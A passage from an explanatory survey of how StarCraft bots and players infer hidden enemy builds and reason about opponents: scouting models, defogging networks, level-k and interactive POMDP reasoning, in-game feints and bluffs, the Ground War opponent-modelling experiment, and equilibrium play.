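They trained and tested the model on 509 games between Protoss and Terran players, from the Terran side. Scouting peaked between about two and a half and four minutes into the game. The chance of spotting an existing Robotics Facility was 0.37, compared with 0.18 for a Robotics Support Bay, a more advanced building that depends on it. If a player starts at even odds that the building exists, one failed look lowers the probability to about 39 per cent for the Robotics Facility and 45 per cent for the Support Bay. Random deletion, as used in the two earlier studies, does not reproduce this difference between buildings.

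From the start of scouting, the model estimated the numbers of basic Protoss soldiers better than historical averages. Its estimates were worse for workers because nearly all players build them at the same rate, which makes the average hard to improve on.

In one example game, the Protoss player was preparing to fly a Reaver, a slow and powerful ground unit, behind the Terran lines to kill workers. At about three minutes the Terran scout saw a Robotics Facility, and the model gave more weight to an Observatory, the standard follow-up. Two minutes later the scout saw a Support Bay, whose only purpose is to allow Reavers, and the model's probability of a Reaver rose sharply. The actual Reaver appeared about 30 seconds later. Hostetler and colleagues say they chose this game partly because the scouting was unusually good. They did not test the model in a bot.

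### Filling in the map

A player may know that an army exists but not where it is. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to fill in the hidden parts of the map, a task they called defogging. They divided the map into a grid of at most 16 by 16 squares and counted the visible units of each type in every square. An encoder compresses these counts into a short summary, a memory component carries information forward from earlier moments, and a decoder expands the result into estimated counts for the whole map. The networks learn by comparing their estimates with the true positions, which are recorded in game replays. They can estimate the current state of the map or forecast it up to 30 seconds ahead.

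The dataset had about 65,000 human games. Synnaeve and colleagues compared the networks with simple rules of the kind bots already used, such as leaving each unit where the player last saw it. Their main measure was the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and penalises both missing units and predicting units that aren't there. For hidden units 15 seconds ahead, the best network scored 0.48 and the best simple rule 0.26. For enemy buildings, the scores were 0.94 and 0.88. The rule for buildings worked much like Uriarte and Ontañón's Perfect Memory. Buildings stay where they are, so memory and the game's rules are already enough to predict most of them.

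*Clear the Fog* applied a similar network to 2,200 replays from 11 professionals. The paper tested the network indirectly by training separate classifiers to predict the winner from a snapshot of the game. Their accuracy was 65 per cent with the foggy map, 82.5 per cent with the network's reconstruction and 87.5 per cent with the true map. The test used only 20 snapshots, too few for the exact percentages to mean much.

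Networks of this kind can produce maps that would never occur in a game. If the opponent is equally likely to have ten aircraft or ten tanks, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is five of each. A program that treats this estimate as a real army would prepare for a mixed force that the opponent does not have.

*DefogGAN* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2020) added a second network that learns to tell reconstructed maps from real ones, which pushes the first network towards realistic reconstructions. On about 33,000 professional replays, its squared error for unit counts was 44 per cent lower than that of simply remembering past sightings. But the F1 score for whether units were present rose only from 0.850 to 0.856, so the improvement was mostly in estimating how many units there were. Both scores benefit from counting the player's own units, which are always visible. Jeong and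 colleagues did not test whether the method won more games. More recently, *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) uses a language model to predict, in text, what the player will see a few seconds later.

### From better predictions to more wins

Few of these studies put a predictor into a bot and counted wins. *A Particle Model for State Estimation in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Weber, Mateas and Arnav Jhala, 2011) was an early exception. Their model tracked enemy units that had moved out of sight and improved the performance of their bot, EISBot, by 10 per cent over simpler methods.

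The defogger study gives the most detailed evidence. Synnaeve and colleagues connected their network to a strong rule-based bot and played 1,820 games in each condition against other competitive bots. With ordinary vision, the bot won 61 per cent of its games. They then gave the network's predictions to the rules that choose what to build, to the rules that position the army and decide when to fight, or to both. For comparison, they also ran the bot with the true enemy positions. The table shows win percentages.

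| Information given to the bot | Build choices only | Tactics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True enemy positions | 66 | 57 | 72 |
| Network's estimate of the present | 62 | 57 | 59 |
| Network's forecast, 5 seconds ahead | 66 | 61 | 61 |
| Network's forecast, 30 seconds ahead | 59 | 50 | 49 |

For build choices, the five-second forecast raised the win rate as much as perfect information did. Perfect information raised it by only five percentage points, because the bot still acted on it through rules that its developers had tuned for ordinary vision. When only the tactical rules received the true positions, the win rate fell. The network's estimates caused a further problem in tactics because they fluctuated. A low estimate sent the army into battle, and a higher one moments later made it retreat, losing units each way. Errors in build choices do less damage because the bot can correct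 them with the next units it trains.

*Clear the Fog* also tested its network in a bot, which attacked when the predicted chance of winning passed 69 per cent. The bot had a higher win rate than the original bot against seven of eight opponents, in ten games against each. The original bot decided when to attack from a simple ratio of army sizes, so the gain may come from the new attack rule rather than the better view of the enemy.

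In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018) describe a bot that chose among 25 build orders without a separate prediction step. Every five seconds, a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, estimated the chance of winning with each build order. The bot switched when another build order's estimate was at least one percentage point higher. The researchers first trained the network on 2.8 million games with random switches, then refined it on games where the bot mostly followed the network's choices.

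The win rate rose from 79 to between 88 and 89 per cent against opponents from training, and from 39 to around 60 per cent against an unfamiliar version of Locutus, a strong Protoss bot. The comparison bot never changed its build order during a game, so these gains measure the value of switching at good moments, including switches that depended on the bot's own position.

Gehring and colleagues then trained some versions of the network to also predict the opponent's hidden units. In the two games they plotted, the predictions closely followed the real numbers, but the extra task barely changed win rates. Networks that received only visible units won 87.9 per cent of games with the task and 87.8 per cent without it, while those that also received remembered units won 88.8 per cent with it and 88.6 per cent without. The network may already have learned what it needed about the opponent from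 wins and losses, or the 25 fixed build orders may have given it too few ways to use more detailed knowledge.

Later work has used prediction to improve scouting. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), trained a network on human replays to predict the opponent's units, research and important building locations. They fed the network's internal summary to their playing agent, and every 30 seconds they rewarded the agent if the prediction had become more accurate. This reward meant the agent did not have to learn the benefits of scouting from wins and losses many minutes later. They report that it improved both scouting and play. Their agent won 35 of 65 games against four professionals, but they had also changed other parts of its training, so that result does not show how much the predictor contributed.

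### Whether bots act on what they see

Predicting an opponent's moves helps a bot only if it scouts and changes its plan in response. Cho and colleagues examined 16 early competition bots and found that only six scouted. Four of those used the scout mainly to harass the enemy, and one used it to observe as a human would. Scouting matters less in Generals.io, which, unlike StarCraft, shows players public totals. Straka and colleagues explain that players can tell from these totals whether an opponent is expanding and how large a hidden army could be.

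By 2020 bots were responding to what they saw. Amos-Binks and Weber (Bryan, not Ben), in *Risk Management* (2023), studied the 2020 AIIDE tournament, in which 13 bots played about 150 games against each of the others. They looked at two threats with clear counters: aircraft, which only some units can shoot, and cloaked units, which are invisible without a detector. At 30-second intervals in 11,695 replays, they measured how much each bot had invested in the counters. They compared the change after a bot first saw a threat with the change in games where no sighting had happened, adjusting for the bot, the game and the time. This helps to distinguish bots that respond to a sighting from bots that build anti-aircraft units at the same minute in every game.

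Bots invested more in counters after sighting either aircraft or cloaked units. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated increase was 0.30 for aircraft, or about 35 per cent, and 4.13 for cloaked units. Amos-Binks and Weber read the second figure as 413 per cent, but a logarithmic change of 4.13 is about a 62-fold increase. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because their measure adds one to the value of the counters before taking the logarithm, so a bot that goes from no detectors to about 61 points' worth shows the same change. The size of the response to aircraft is also uncertain, since a second statistical method estimated it at 3.68, but both methods indicate that bots reacted.

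Investment was also higher in the 30 seconds before a first sighting, which Amos-Binks and Weber interpret as anticipation. The increase could come from inference or from a build order whose timing happens to suit common threats. Their second method could not distinguish between the two because first sightings came at nearly the same time in every game. Bots also differed in how they responded. McRave hardly responded to aircraft until very late in the game, and its developer confirmed that the 2020 version built no early defence against them.

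A bot can react to a sighting without a forecast by following a rule such as "build detectors after seeing a cloaked unit". McRave's developer called this "panic buying". The StarCraft II agent in *TStarBot-X* (2020) learned similar responses through training, and built more Overseers (flying detectors) against opponents with Lurkers, which attack from underground. A forecast is useful when the counter takes longer to build than the threat takes to arrive.

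### Where the inference fails

Rare builds are hard to infer because a model can only choose among the possibilities it includes. Between 7 and 22 per cent of Protoss games in Weber and Mateas's collection fitted none of the six strategies and were labelled "unknown". Synnaeve and Bessière's model includes only build trees from its training replays, so any new build tree has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

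In the worked example, suppose the opponent is secretly building soldiers next to the player's own base. The scout finds the enemy base almost empty, which would happen only 2 per cent of the time with a rush, 1 per cent with an expansion and 2 per cent with hidden technology. A model with only those three builds gives them probabilities of 40, 33 and 27 per cent, with no sign that all three are wrong. If the model had initially given the secret attack a probability of just 2 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of leaving the base almost empty, the scouting result would have raised the attack's probability to 55 per cent.

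Balance patches, in which the developer changes the cost, strength or build time of units, can make learned timings wrong. The original StarCraft no longer receives them, so old replays remain useful, but StarCraft II has had many. Suppose players used to complete a certain set of buildings at 200 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and a patch moves the average to 180. Under the old bell curve, 180 seconds is about one-seventh as likely as 200, so the model will favour the wrong buildings. Synnaeve and Bessière's model can relearn its curves from 1,000 replays in a tenth of a second, but players first have to play those games and may take weeks to settle on new builds.

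An opponent can also change the likelihoods deliberately, for example by building a decoy factory or killing scouts. If the expanding player in the worked example gets better at killing scouts, scouts might see no second base 60 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. The chance of an expansion after the first sighting would then be 41 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Synnaeve and Bessière mention professionals who mine gas early to suggest advanced units and then rush, and call detecting such fakes a hard problem.

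Predicting an opponent's build can fail even without the fog of war. Cho and colleagues found this when they analysed a few dozen games between humans and a bot called Xelnaga. The bot always built Dark Templar, which are cloaked soldiers, and did nothing to hide the buildings they require. Most of the humans saw those buildings and switched to Observers, which detect cloaked units. The best algorithm did no better in these games than always guessing "Observer", with or without the fog. It made its predictions from the human's base, but the humans chose their builds in response to what they had seen in Xelnaga's.

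## Predicting how the opponent will react and moving first

As in the games against Xelnaga, opponents can respond only to what they have seen or guessed, so their reaction to a move depends on what they know.

Suppose a player is considering taking a second base early. They expect the opponent to rush with probability 0.7 after seeing the new base and 0.2 otherwise. If an enemy scout has an even chance of seeing it, the overall probability of a rush is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. Killing the scout before it sees the base lowers this to 0.2, provided the opponent does not take the loss of the scout as a warning.

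Professional players make predictions of this kind weeks before a match. *Mind Games*, an article by Rage on the fan site TeamLiquid, describes how Flash, a Terran player, beat the Protoss player Stork in the final of a Korean league. Flash had reached the final by playing cautiously and relying on a strong late game, while other Terrans attacked earlier and usually failed. Stork expected Flash to play cautiously again and prepared greedy builds to get ahead economically. Flash predicted this and rushed three times against those builds.

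### Reasoning one step deeper

Economists describe this kind of thinking with level-k models, which *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) credits to Nagel and to Stahl and Wilson, who published separately in 1995. A level-0 player acts without considering the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the policy that does best against level 0 (the best response), a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In the cycle of openings, Flash's cautious style is closest to heavy defence, so we can take heavy defence as level 0.

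| Level | Expects the opponent to choose | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | Heavy defence |
| 1 | Heavy defence | Greedy economy |
| 2 | Greedy economy | Rush |
| 3 | Rush | Heavy defence |
| 4 | Heavy defence | Greedy economy |

Stork reasoned at level 1 and Flash at level 2. If Stork had ignored Flash's habits and simply defended, as a level-0 player does, Flash would have lost, because a rush fails against heavy defence. In this cycle, a player who reasons one level deeper than the opponent wins, one who reasons two levels deeper loses, and one who reasons three levels deeper chooses the same opening as the opponent. To use the model, a player has to estimate the opponent's level and reason exactly one level deeper.

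Deeper reasoning is less risky in some other games. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the "beauty contest", in which players guess a number and the winner is closest to a set fraction of the average guess. If the range is 0 to 100, the fraction is two-thirds and level 0 guesses 50, then level 1 guesses 33 and level 2 guesses 22. The guesses approach zero, the Nash equilibrium, as the level rises, though people usually stop after a few steps. In the cycle of openings, deeper reasoning never settles on a single build, and the equilibrium is to choose each with probability one-third.

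Level-k models assume that each player is certain of the opponent's level. Cognitive hierarchy models, which Camerer and colleagues introduced in 2004, drop this assumption and have each player respond to a mixture of lower levels. Suppose the opponent is at level 1 with probability p and at level 0 otherwise. With the earlier scores of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a rush has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and a greedy economy has an expected value of 1 − p. The rush is better only when p is above two-thirds. A player who puts p at 60 per cent should therefore still build the economy, even though the opponent is probably at level 1.

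A series of games gives players evidence about each other's depth. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a model of repeated rock-paper-scissors in which players update their beliefs about the opponent's level after each round. In StarCraft, suppose levels 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, and each player chooses their level's opening 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent. If the opponent opens with a greedy economy, the probability of level 1 rises to 80 per cent. The chance of another greedy economy in the next game is then 66 per cent, and a rush is the best choice. This assumes that the opponent stays at the same level, but one who has just lost to a rush may well switch.

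Some programs that model an opponent's level of reasoning cannot update their beliefs about that level during play. According to *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), one example is GR2, an earlier learning system that builds a fixed distribution over levels into its training. The 2025 framework updates its beliefs periodically and responds to whole strategies instead of single actions.

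Working out how deeply an opponent reasons is a separate skill from reasoning at a given depth. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests the two separately. In one condition, the researchers describe the opponent's level of reasoning to a language model. In the other, the model, like a StarCraft player, gets no description but can look up the opponent's past choices.

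A player can also predict an opponent without recursive reasoning. For example, a player could have predicted Skynet's opening from a table of its past openings. Xie and colleagues add that predicting an opponent's next action does not by itself show that a model is tracking how the opponent's state changes.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Level-k treats an opening as a single choice, but both players keep getting new information and revising their plans during a match. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) sets out a method for planning under these conditions. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent that cannot see everything. The agent keeps a belief over possible states of the world, updates it after each observation and chooses actions for their long-term value. A POMDP represents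 any other agent only as random noise in how the world changes.

An interactive POMDP adds the other agent to the states that the belief covers. If S is the set of physical states and Mⱼ the set of possible models of opponent j, the player holds a belief over S × Mⱼ, meaning every pairing of a state with a model. The simplest opponent models are fixed action probabilities. More sophisticated ones include the opponent's own beliefs and preferences, and assume that the opponent acts rationally on them. After each action, the player updates the belief as follows:

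1. For each pairing, work out what the opponent would probably have done.
2. Work out how that action and the player's own would have changed the world.
3. Work out what the opponent would then have seen, and how their belief would have changed.
4. Give more weight to pairings that make the player's own latest observation likely.

The StarCraft predictors in the previous section omit the third step. They estimate the opponent's units or plans without tracking what the opponent knows.

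Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the method with a game in which one of two doors hides a prize and the other a tiger. A player gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. Listening for the tiger's growl loses the player 1 point and indicates the correct door for the tiger 85 per cent of the time. A player who looks one move ahead should open a door only when at least 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. In the two-player version, opening either door puts the tiger behind a random door for the next turn.

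Imagine a player who hears two growls in a row from the left. If the other player might have opened a door between the growls, with a chance of 20 per cent, the tiger is on the left with a probability of 95 per cent. But if the other player follows the same 90 per cent rule, one growl was not enough to make them open a door. They must still have been listening, so the tiger has not moved, and the probability rises to 97 per cent. The expected value of opening the right-hand door rises from 4.8 to 6.7 points. (The full game also has creaking doors, which provide further evidence of what the other player did.)

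The opponent may be modelling the player too, so the beliefs can nest without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the recursion at a chosen level, with level-0 agents treating everyone else as noise. If the player considers M models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. Ten models and three levels give about 1,000 planning problems, each of which would be far too large in StarCraft. Because of the cut-off, a player can also fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply. Gmytrasiewicz's earlier work with Durfee, the Recursive Modeling Method, also nests models of other agents but lacks the belief updates and planning over many steps.

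Later researchers looked for approximations that need less computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's intentions as though that agent could see everything, so the computation grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning. This assumption is reasonable when the other agent has good sensors, but in StarCraft it would remove the reason to hide anything, because the planner would expect its opponent to prepare even for a hidden factory. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) instead trains neural networks to approximate the nested calculations, so most of the computing happens before play begins.

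### Working back from actions to beliefs

A player cannot see the opponent's beliefs, but can sometimes infer them from what the opponent does. Inverse planning is a way of doing this. It assumes that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, given what they believe, and uses Bayes' rule to find the goals and beliefs that best explain their actions. In a common version, the probability of choosing action a is

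P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

where U(a) is the expected value of the action to the person choosing it, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

Suppose the opponent thinks either a rush or a greedy economy is 80 per cent likely, and gives the other two openings 10 per cent each. With β set to 2, an opponent who expects a rush builds heavy defences 76 per cent of the time, and one who expects a greedy economy does so 5 per cent of the time. If the player initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the opponent expects a rush, seeing heavy defences raises it to 88 per cent. The opponent is probably expecting a rush, so the player can build an economy while the opponent waits for an attack.

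The inference can be wrong if the list of explanations leaves out the real one. Some players defend heavily out of habit, and others do it to encourage the response that the inference would lead to. Developers also have to specify the planner, which is difficult for a game with as many possible actions as StarCraft.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network to model other agents without a hand-written planner. Their network, ToMnet, watches agents move around small grids and predicts what they will do next. It has three parts:

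- The character network reads an agent's behaviour in past episodes and summarises what kind of agent it is.
- The mental state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction network combines both summaries with the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will collect and where it will go.

In one experiment, agents with different preferences among four objects moved around an 11 by 11 grid. Most agents received a small penalty for each step, but a fifth received a large one and usually went to the nearest object. When an agent took a long route to an object, ToMnet confidently predicted that the agent would seek that object again. Going to the nearest object revealed little about what an agent liked, so in those cases ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was nearest next time.

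Rabinowitz and colleagues then used neural-network agents. Some could not see the grid, some could see their surroundings but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. They trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. It inferred each agent's type from its past behaviour, without labels. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

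The most relevant experiment for StarCraft adapted the Sally-Anne test, in which psychologists ask a child where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they were away. An agent that could see only a 5 by 5 area first saw its preferred object, then had to walk to another location before returning to collect it. Sometimes the objects swapped places along the way. If this happened out of sight, the agent headed back to where the object had been. ToMnet had access to the object's new position but still predicted that the agent would go to the old one, even if its training had never included a swap. However, it modelled what agents could see imprecisely and overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

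An RTS player needs to make a similar prediction when the opponent has not seen a new factory and will probably keep building the wrong army. But ToMnet's task was easier in several respects. It could observe the whole grid, while a StarCraft player has to guess the true state and what the opponent has seen of it. The agents also acted alone, so none of them held beliefs about an opponent, and ToMnet did not use its predictions to choose actions of its own. Rabinowitz and colleagues list limiting what ToMnet can observe and using it inside an acting agent as future work. In a further experiment, they trained ToMnet to report the agents' beliefs directly, but this required training data in which the agents had reported those beliefs.

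### Acting on the opponent's belief

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can change each other's beliefs only by changing what others see. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises the theory of the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who divided deception into "showing the false" and "hiding the true". StarCraft players do both, often to gain time for an attack.

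Preemption means attacking before the opponent's plan takes effect. Rage's example is a game between July, a Zerg player, and Bisu, a Protoss player known for a flexible build that could lead to Dark Templar. The build depended on scouting, so July made fast Zerglings early to kill Bisu's scouts. Bisu could not see what was coming and knew July's aggressive reputation, so he added defensive cannons. By the time a flying scout left Bisu's base, about a dozen Hydralisks (ranged Zerg soldiers) were already destroying the cannons. They went on to destroy the building producing the first Dark Templar about a second before the unit was finished. July had to predict when the Dark Templar would arrive and stop Bisu from learning how large the attack would be.

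Liquipedia's *iloveoov Fake Mech*, a strategy guide on a StarCraft wiki, describes a Terran build that misleads the Zerg opponent and attacks before they are ready. The Terran player starts with vehicles and aircraft, which could lead to an army of either vehicles or infantry. The Zerg player needs a different counter to each and often cannot tell which is coming. The Terran player then attacks with tanks and infantry before the Zerg player can produce Defilers, which protect nearby units from ranged attacks. This timing leaves the Terran player with fewer production buildings for a long game, and they often lose if the Defilers arrive in time.

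In a feint, the player threatens one thing in order to do another. Liquipedia's *2 Rax Academy (vs. Zerg)* describes an opening in which the Terran player pretends to attack with infantry. The Zerg player spends money on defensive structures, and the Terran player takes a second base instead of training more soldiers. In terms of the cycle, the Terran player threatens a rush, provokes a heavy defence and profits from a greedy economy.

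The Game Haus reports a more elaborate case from a StarCraft II final between the Protoss player Stats and the Zerg player soO. Stats took an exposed base early and built a Stargate there, as players did on that map when preparing Carriers, which are powerful but expensive aircraft. Carrier builds are vulnerable for a short time, so soO began preparing a large Hydralisk attack. But Stats had invested in production buildings for ground troops, and attacked with Adepts, which are strong against Hydralisks. The plan required Stats to predict how soO would interpret the buildings and which units soO would choose in response.

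Players also hide buildings so that the opponent prepares for a weaker position than the real one. GosuGamers describes a game in which HuK's attack severely damaged MVP's economy, but income from a hidden base kept MVP in the game. Liquipedia's *Scouting* lists a lack of buildings in the enemy base as a sign that they are somewhere else. It says that in two games the professional Welmu went six minutes without scouting the opponent's base while he searched for hidden buildings.

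Later in the same game, HuK started a Dark Shrine, which allows Dark Templar. After MVP scouted it, HuK cancelled it and added two Stargates instead. HuK seems to have cancelled because MVP saw the building, but a player can also plan the cancellation, as in the trick Solandri described. Cancelling a building in StarCraft II loses 25 per cent of its cost, which is a fairly small loss if the opponent then spends more on the wrong counter.

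Whether a bluff helps depends on how often opponents see through it. Suppose a player starts some defensive buildings, cancels them and rushes. The opponent sees the buildings with probability 0.6. An opponent who believes them chooses a greedy economy and loses, while one who sees through the bluff builds defences and wins. If the opponent sees nothing, assume the rush breaks even on average. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and the cancelled buildings lower the player's expected result by 0.1, the expected value is 0.6(1 − 2q) − 0.1, where q is the probability that an opponent who sees the buildings is not fooled. This is positive only if q is below about 42 per cent. A bluff that works in one tournament may therefore lose games in the next, once opponents have studied the replays.

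*Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) analyses such choices mathematically. Two players each plan one of two actions, and may learn something about the other's plan before acting. Players choose an action more often if its preparation is harder to observe. Decoys, which hide the real plan when they work, help most against an opponent who has the initiative.

Programs can feint without having a separate model of the opponent. *AI Deception* (2023) cites game data in which AlphaStar sent forces somewhere as a distraction. People also find feints difficult to detect. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes a military wargame in which one side attempted nine feints. A prediction program identified four and the human staff three, even though no forces were hidden. Nine cases are too few to show that either was better.

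### The Ground War experiment

A planner needs some assumption about the opponent's replies, and a wrong assumption can be worse than a very crude one. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, measured this in Ground War, a simple two-player RTS game. The map has 8 to 10 locations joined by paths. Each side starts with one location and a force of 100. It can split its force and send parts to neighbouring locations, but it cannot cancel an order. The planners' score counts five points for each location held and one for each surviving unit of force. The game has no economy or unit types, and they switched off the fog of war.

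The researchers tested two planners. Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its effort on the actions that look promising. Rolling-horizon evolution starts with a sequence of up to four actions, changes it at random and keeps the new version if it scores better. After 50 attempts, it carries out the first action in the sequence and plans again.

Both planners simulate the future, so each had to assume something about what the opponent would do. The options included:

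- No model, which means that the opponent issues no new orders.
- Random orders.
- One of six scripted opponents, which differed in the advantage they needed before attacking, when they withdrew, and the order in which they considered their options.
- For tree search only, a second tree in which the planner chose the opponent's actions for it, using the same method as for its own.

Goodman and Lucas measured the effect of accuracy by giving the planners 100 variants of H3, a cautious script that attacks only with a ten-to-one advantage, as opponent models. They ran 2,000 games with each variant. Evolution benefited only when the model's attack threshold was very close to H3's. With a more aggressive model, it did worse than when it assumed the opponent would do nothing. Tree search did better with any of the variants than with no model. Against a different script, H0, a very inaccurate model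 reduced tree search's performance only slightly.

They then ran one tournament for each planner. Each tournament included the six scripts and seven versions of the planner, and every pair played 500 games. The table shows average win percentages, first over the whole tournament and then against the six scripts alone.

| Planner and opponent model | Whole tournament | Six scripts only |
|---|---|---|
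| Evolution, no model | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| Evolution, best scripted model | 53.9 | 58.6 |
| Evolution, random model | 51.2 | 51.4 |
| Tree search, no model | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Tree search, best scripted model | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Tree search, random model | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| Tree search, opponent modelled in its own tree | 54.5 | 53.0 |

Evolution did best with no model, and this version also beat every version with a scripted model in direct matches. An accurate model improved results too little to make up for the losses when the model was wrong. With H0 as its model, evolution won 65.4 per cent of games against H0 itself, compared with 62.8 per cent without a model. Against H4, a much more cautious script, the same model reduced its win rate from 61.2 to 49.6 per cent.

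The effect of opponent modelling on tree search depended on the opponent. Scripted models helped against the scripts but hurt against other versions of tree search, which behave quite differently. Modelling the opponent in its own tree had the reverse effect, as expected, because this method assumes the opponent plans in the same way. It led no model by 1.1 percentage points over the whole tournament, which could be due to chance. But an accurate model could make a clear difference. Against H3, tree search won 56.6 per cent of games when it used H3 as its model and 49.6 per cent when it used no model.

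Goodman and Lucas suspected that evolution was more sensitive to errors because it gives equal effort to all four actions in its plan, while tree search concentrates on the next action. A wrong prediction about the opponent's third move can therefore ruin the whole evolved plan. They tested this by shortening the plans to two actions and then one. Evolution became somewhat more tolerant of errors, but its results still fell steeply as the opponent model got worse, so plan length explains only part of the difference.

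Adding any opponent model roughly doubled the time per decision, from 0.8 to 1.6 milliseconds for evolution and from 1.6 to about 3.2 for tree search. The scripts took less than a microsecond. Most of the extra time came from simulating the opponent's actions, since the program recalculates the game whenever someone acts. Every version got 50 attempts in the tournaments, however long they took. With equal time, the version with no model could have made about twice as many attempts, so the comparison favoured the versions with a model.

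The experiment is good evidence that a fixed model can do more harm than good, but weaker evidence about reading an opponent in StarCraft, because the planners saw the same map as their opponents and never had to estimate what the opponent knew. They also kept the same model throughout a game, however badly it predicted the opponent's moves. Goodman and Lucas expect updating the model during play to help if it makes the model more accurate, though the real opponent might still be unlike anything the model can represent.

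A program can also combine several models of its opponent in case one is wrong. Goodman and Lucas describe earlier work by Sturtevant and Bowling on the card game Spades. A correct model gave the best results and a wrong one could lead to heavy losses, while a mixture of three models was more reliable against unknown opponents. Sturtevant and Bowling also found that a wrong model sometimes helped, because it made the player act in ways that the opponent's own model did not predict.

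### How human players read each other

Strong players rarely consider every possible explanation. In Blizzard's *Midgame Moves*, the commentator Kevin "RotterdaM" van der Kooi describes how they rule some out. A Zerg player may fear an attack by Zealots, the basic Protoss soldiers. If the Zerg player then sees the Protoss player mining gas from four sources, heavier units become the main concern, because a Zealot attack does not need so much gas. This is similar to the Bayesian updates in the previous section, but the player can draw the conclusion from a single fact about how much gas the attack needs.

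Players also adjust their predictions to the individual opponent. According to van der Kooi, a Dark Shrine usually means that a Protoss player facing Zerg will make a few Archons (strong units formed by merging two templar) and harass the enemy. The player sOs can do much more with Dark Templar, so the same building leaves more possible plans. Solar, a Zerg player, may build the structure for Hydralisks and still attack with the same units as before. A model trained on average players would tend to make overconfident predictions about both.

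Researchers have little data on how players make these judgements, because replays record players' actions but not their reasoning. The position paper *Esports Agents with a Theory of Mind* (Shergadwala and Seif El-Nasr, 2021) argues that researchers should ask the players. It proposes showing recorded games to players, who would label the intentions and attention behind each action, and then interviewing experts about their labels. Players could also correct the probabilities in a model directly. The proposal is mainly meant to help with coaching, since a program that wins games cannot necessarily explain an opponent's plan to a student. The paper reports no results and acknowledges that existing models of theory of mind are too simple for games this complex.

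Labels of this kind may be unreliable because players who know how a game ended may remember being more certain than they were. Researchers could reduce this problem by showing a player the replay as they originally saw it, with the fog of war on, and pausing to ask what they think the opponent has seen. Cho and colleagues' tool extracts each player's view from replays, so the necessary information is available. The answers would also provide a record of what each player believed at the time, which Rabinowitz and colleagues could obtain only from artificial agents.

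## Playing well without predicting the opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a player who cannot predict the opponent can still choose openings in proportions that no opponent can beat. This is the strongest argument against the claim that a program must predict its opponent to play well. A one-on-one StarCraft match is zero-sum if both players care only about winning.

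### A mix of openings that nobody can beat

The earlier examples treated every favourable match-up in the cycle of openings as a certain win. Suppose instead that a rush beats a greedy economy 80 per cent of the time, a greedy economy beats heavy defence 70 per cent, and heavy defence beats a rush 75 per cent, and that each player wins half the time when both choose the same opening. The table shows the player's win percentages.

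| Player's opening | Against rush | Against economy | Against defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50 | 80 | 25 |
| Greedy economy | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Heavy defence | 75 | 30 | 50 |

The Nash equilibrium is the mix that does equally well against all three replies. In a three-way cycle, each opening's share is proportional to the size of the advantage in the match-up between the other two. Economy does 20 points better than even against defence, defence does 25 points better than even against rush, and rush does 30 points better than even against economy. The shares of rush, economy and defence are therefore in the ratio 20 : 25 : 30, or 26.7, 33.3 and 40 per cent.

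Against a rush, this mix wins 0.267 × 50 + 0.333 × 20 + 0.4 × 75 = 50 per cent of games. It also wins 50 per cent against an economy and against defence, so it breaks even against any combination of the three. Knowing the percentages doesn't help an opponent, as long as the player picks at random each time.

Now suppose the player has studied an opponent and estimates that they rush 60 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly. If the estimate is right, always defending wins 0.6 × 75 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 61 per cent of games. If it is wrong and the opponent always expands, always defending wins only 30 per cent. If these are the only two possibilities, always defending is better than the equilibrium mix only when the player is more than about 65 per cent sure of the estimate.

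Exploitability measures this risk as the amount a policy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Exploitability is zero for the equilibrium mix, 20 points for pure defence, and 11 points for the opponent who rushes too often.

Equilibrium play does better than break even when the opponent makes plain mistakes. Suppose an opponent always rushes, but does it so badly that the attack wins 10 percentage points less often than a normal rush in every match-up. The equilibrium mix beats this player 60 per cent of the time, with no need to identify the weakness. A real game involves thousands of decisions, and an opponent can make small errors in many of them.

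### Poker

Poker researchers used this approach to beat professionals. They measure results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

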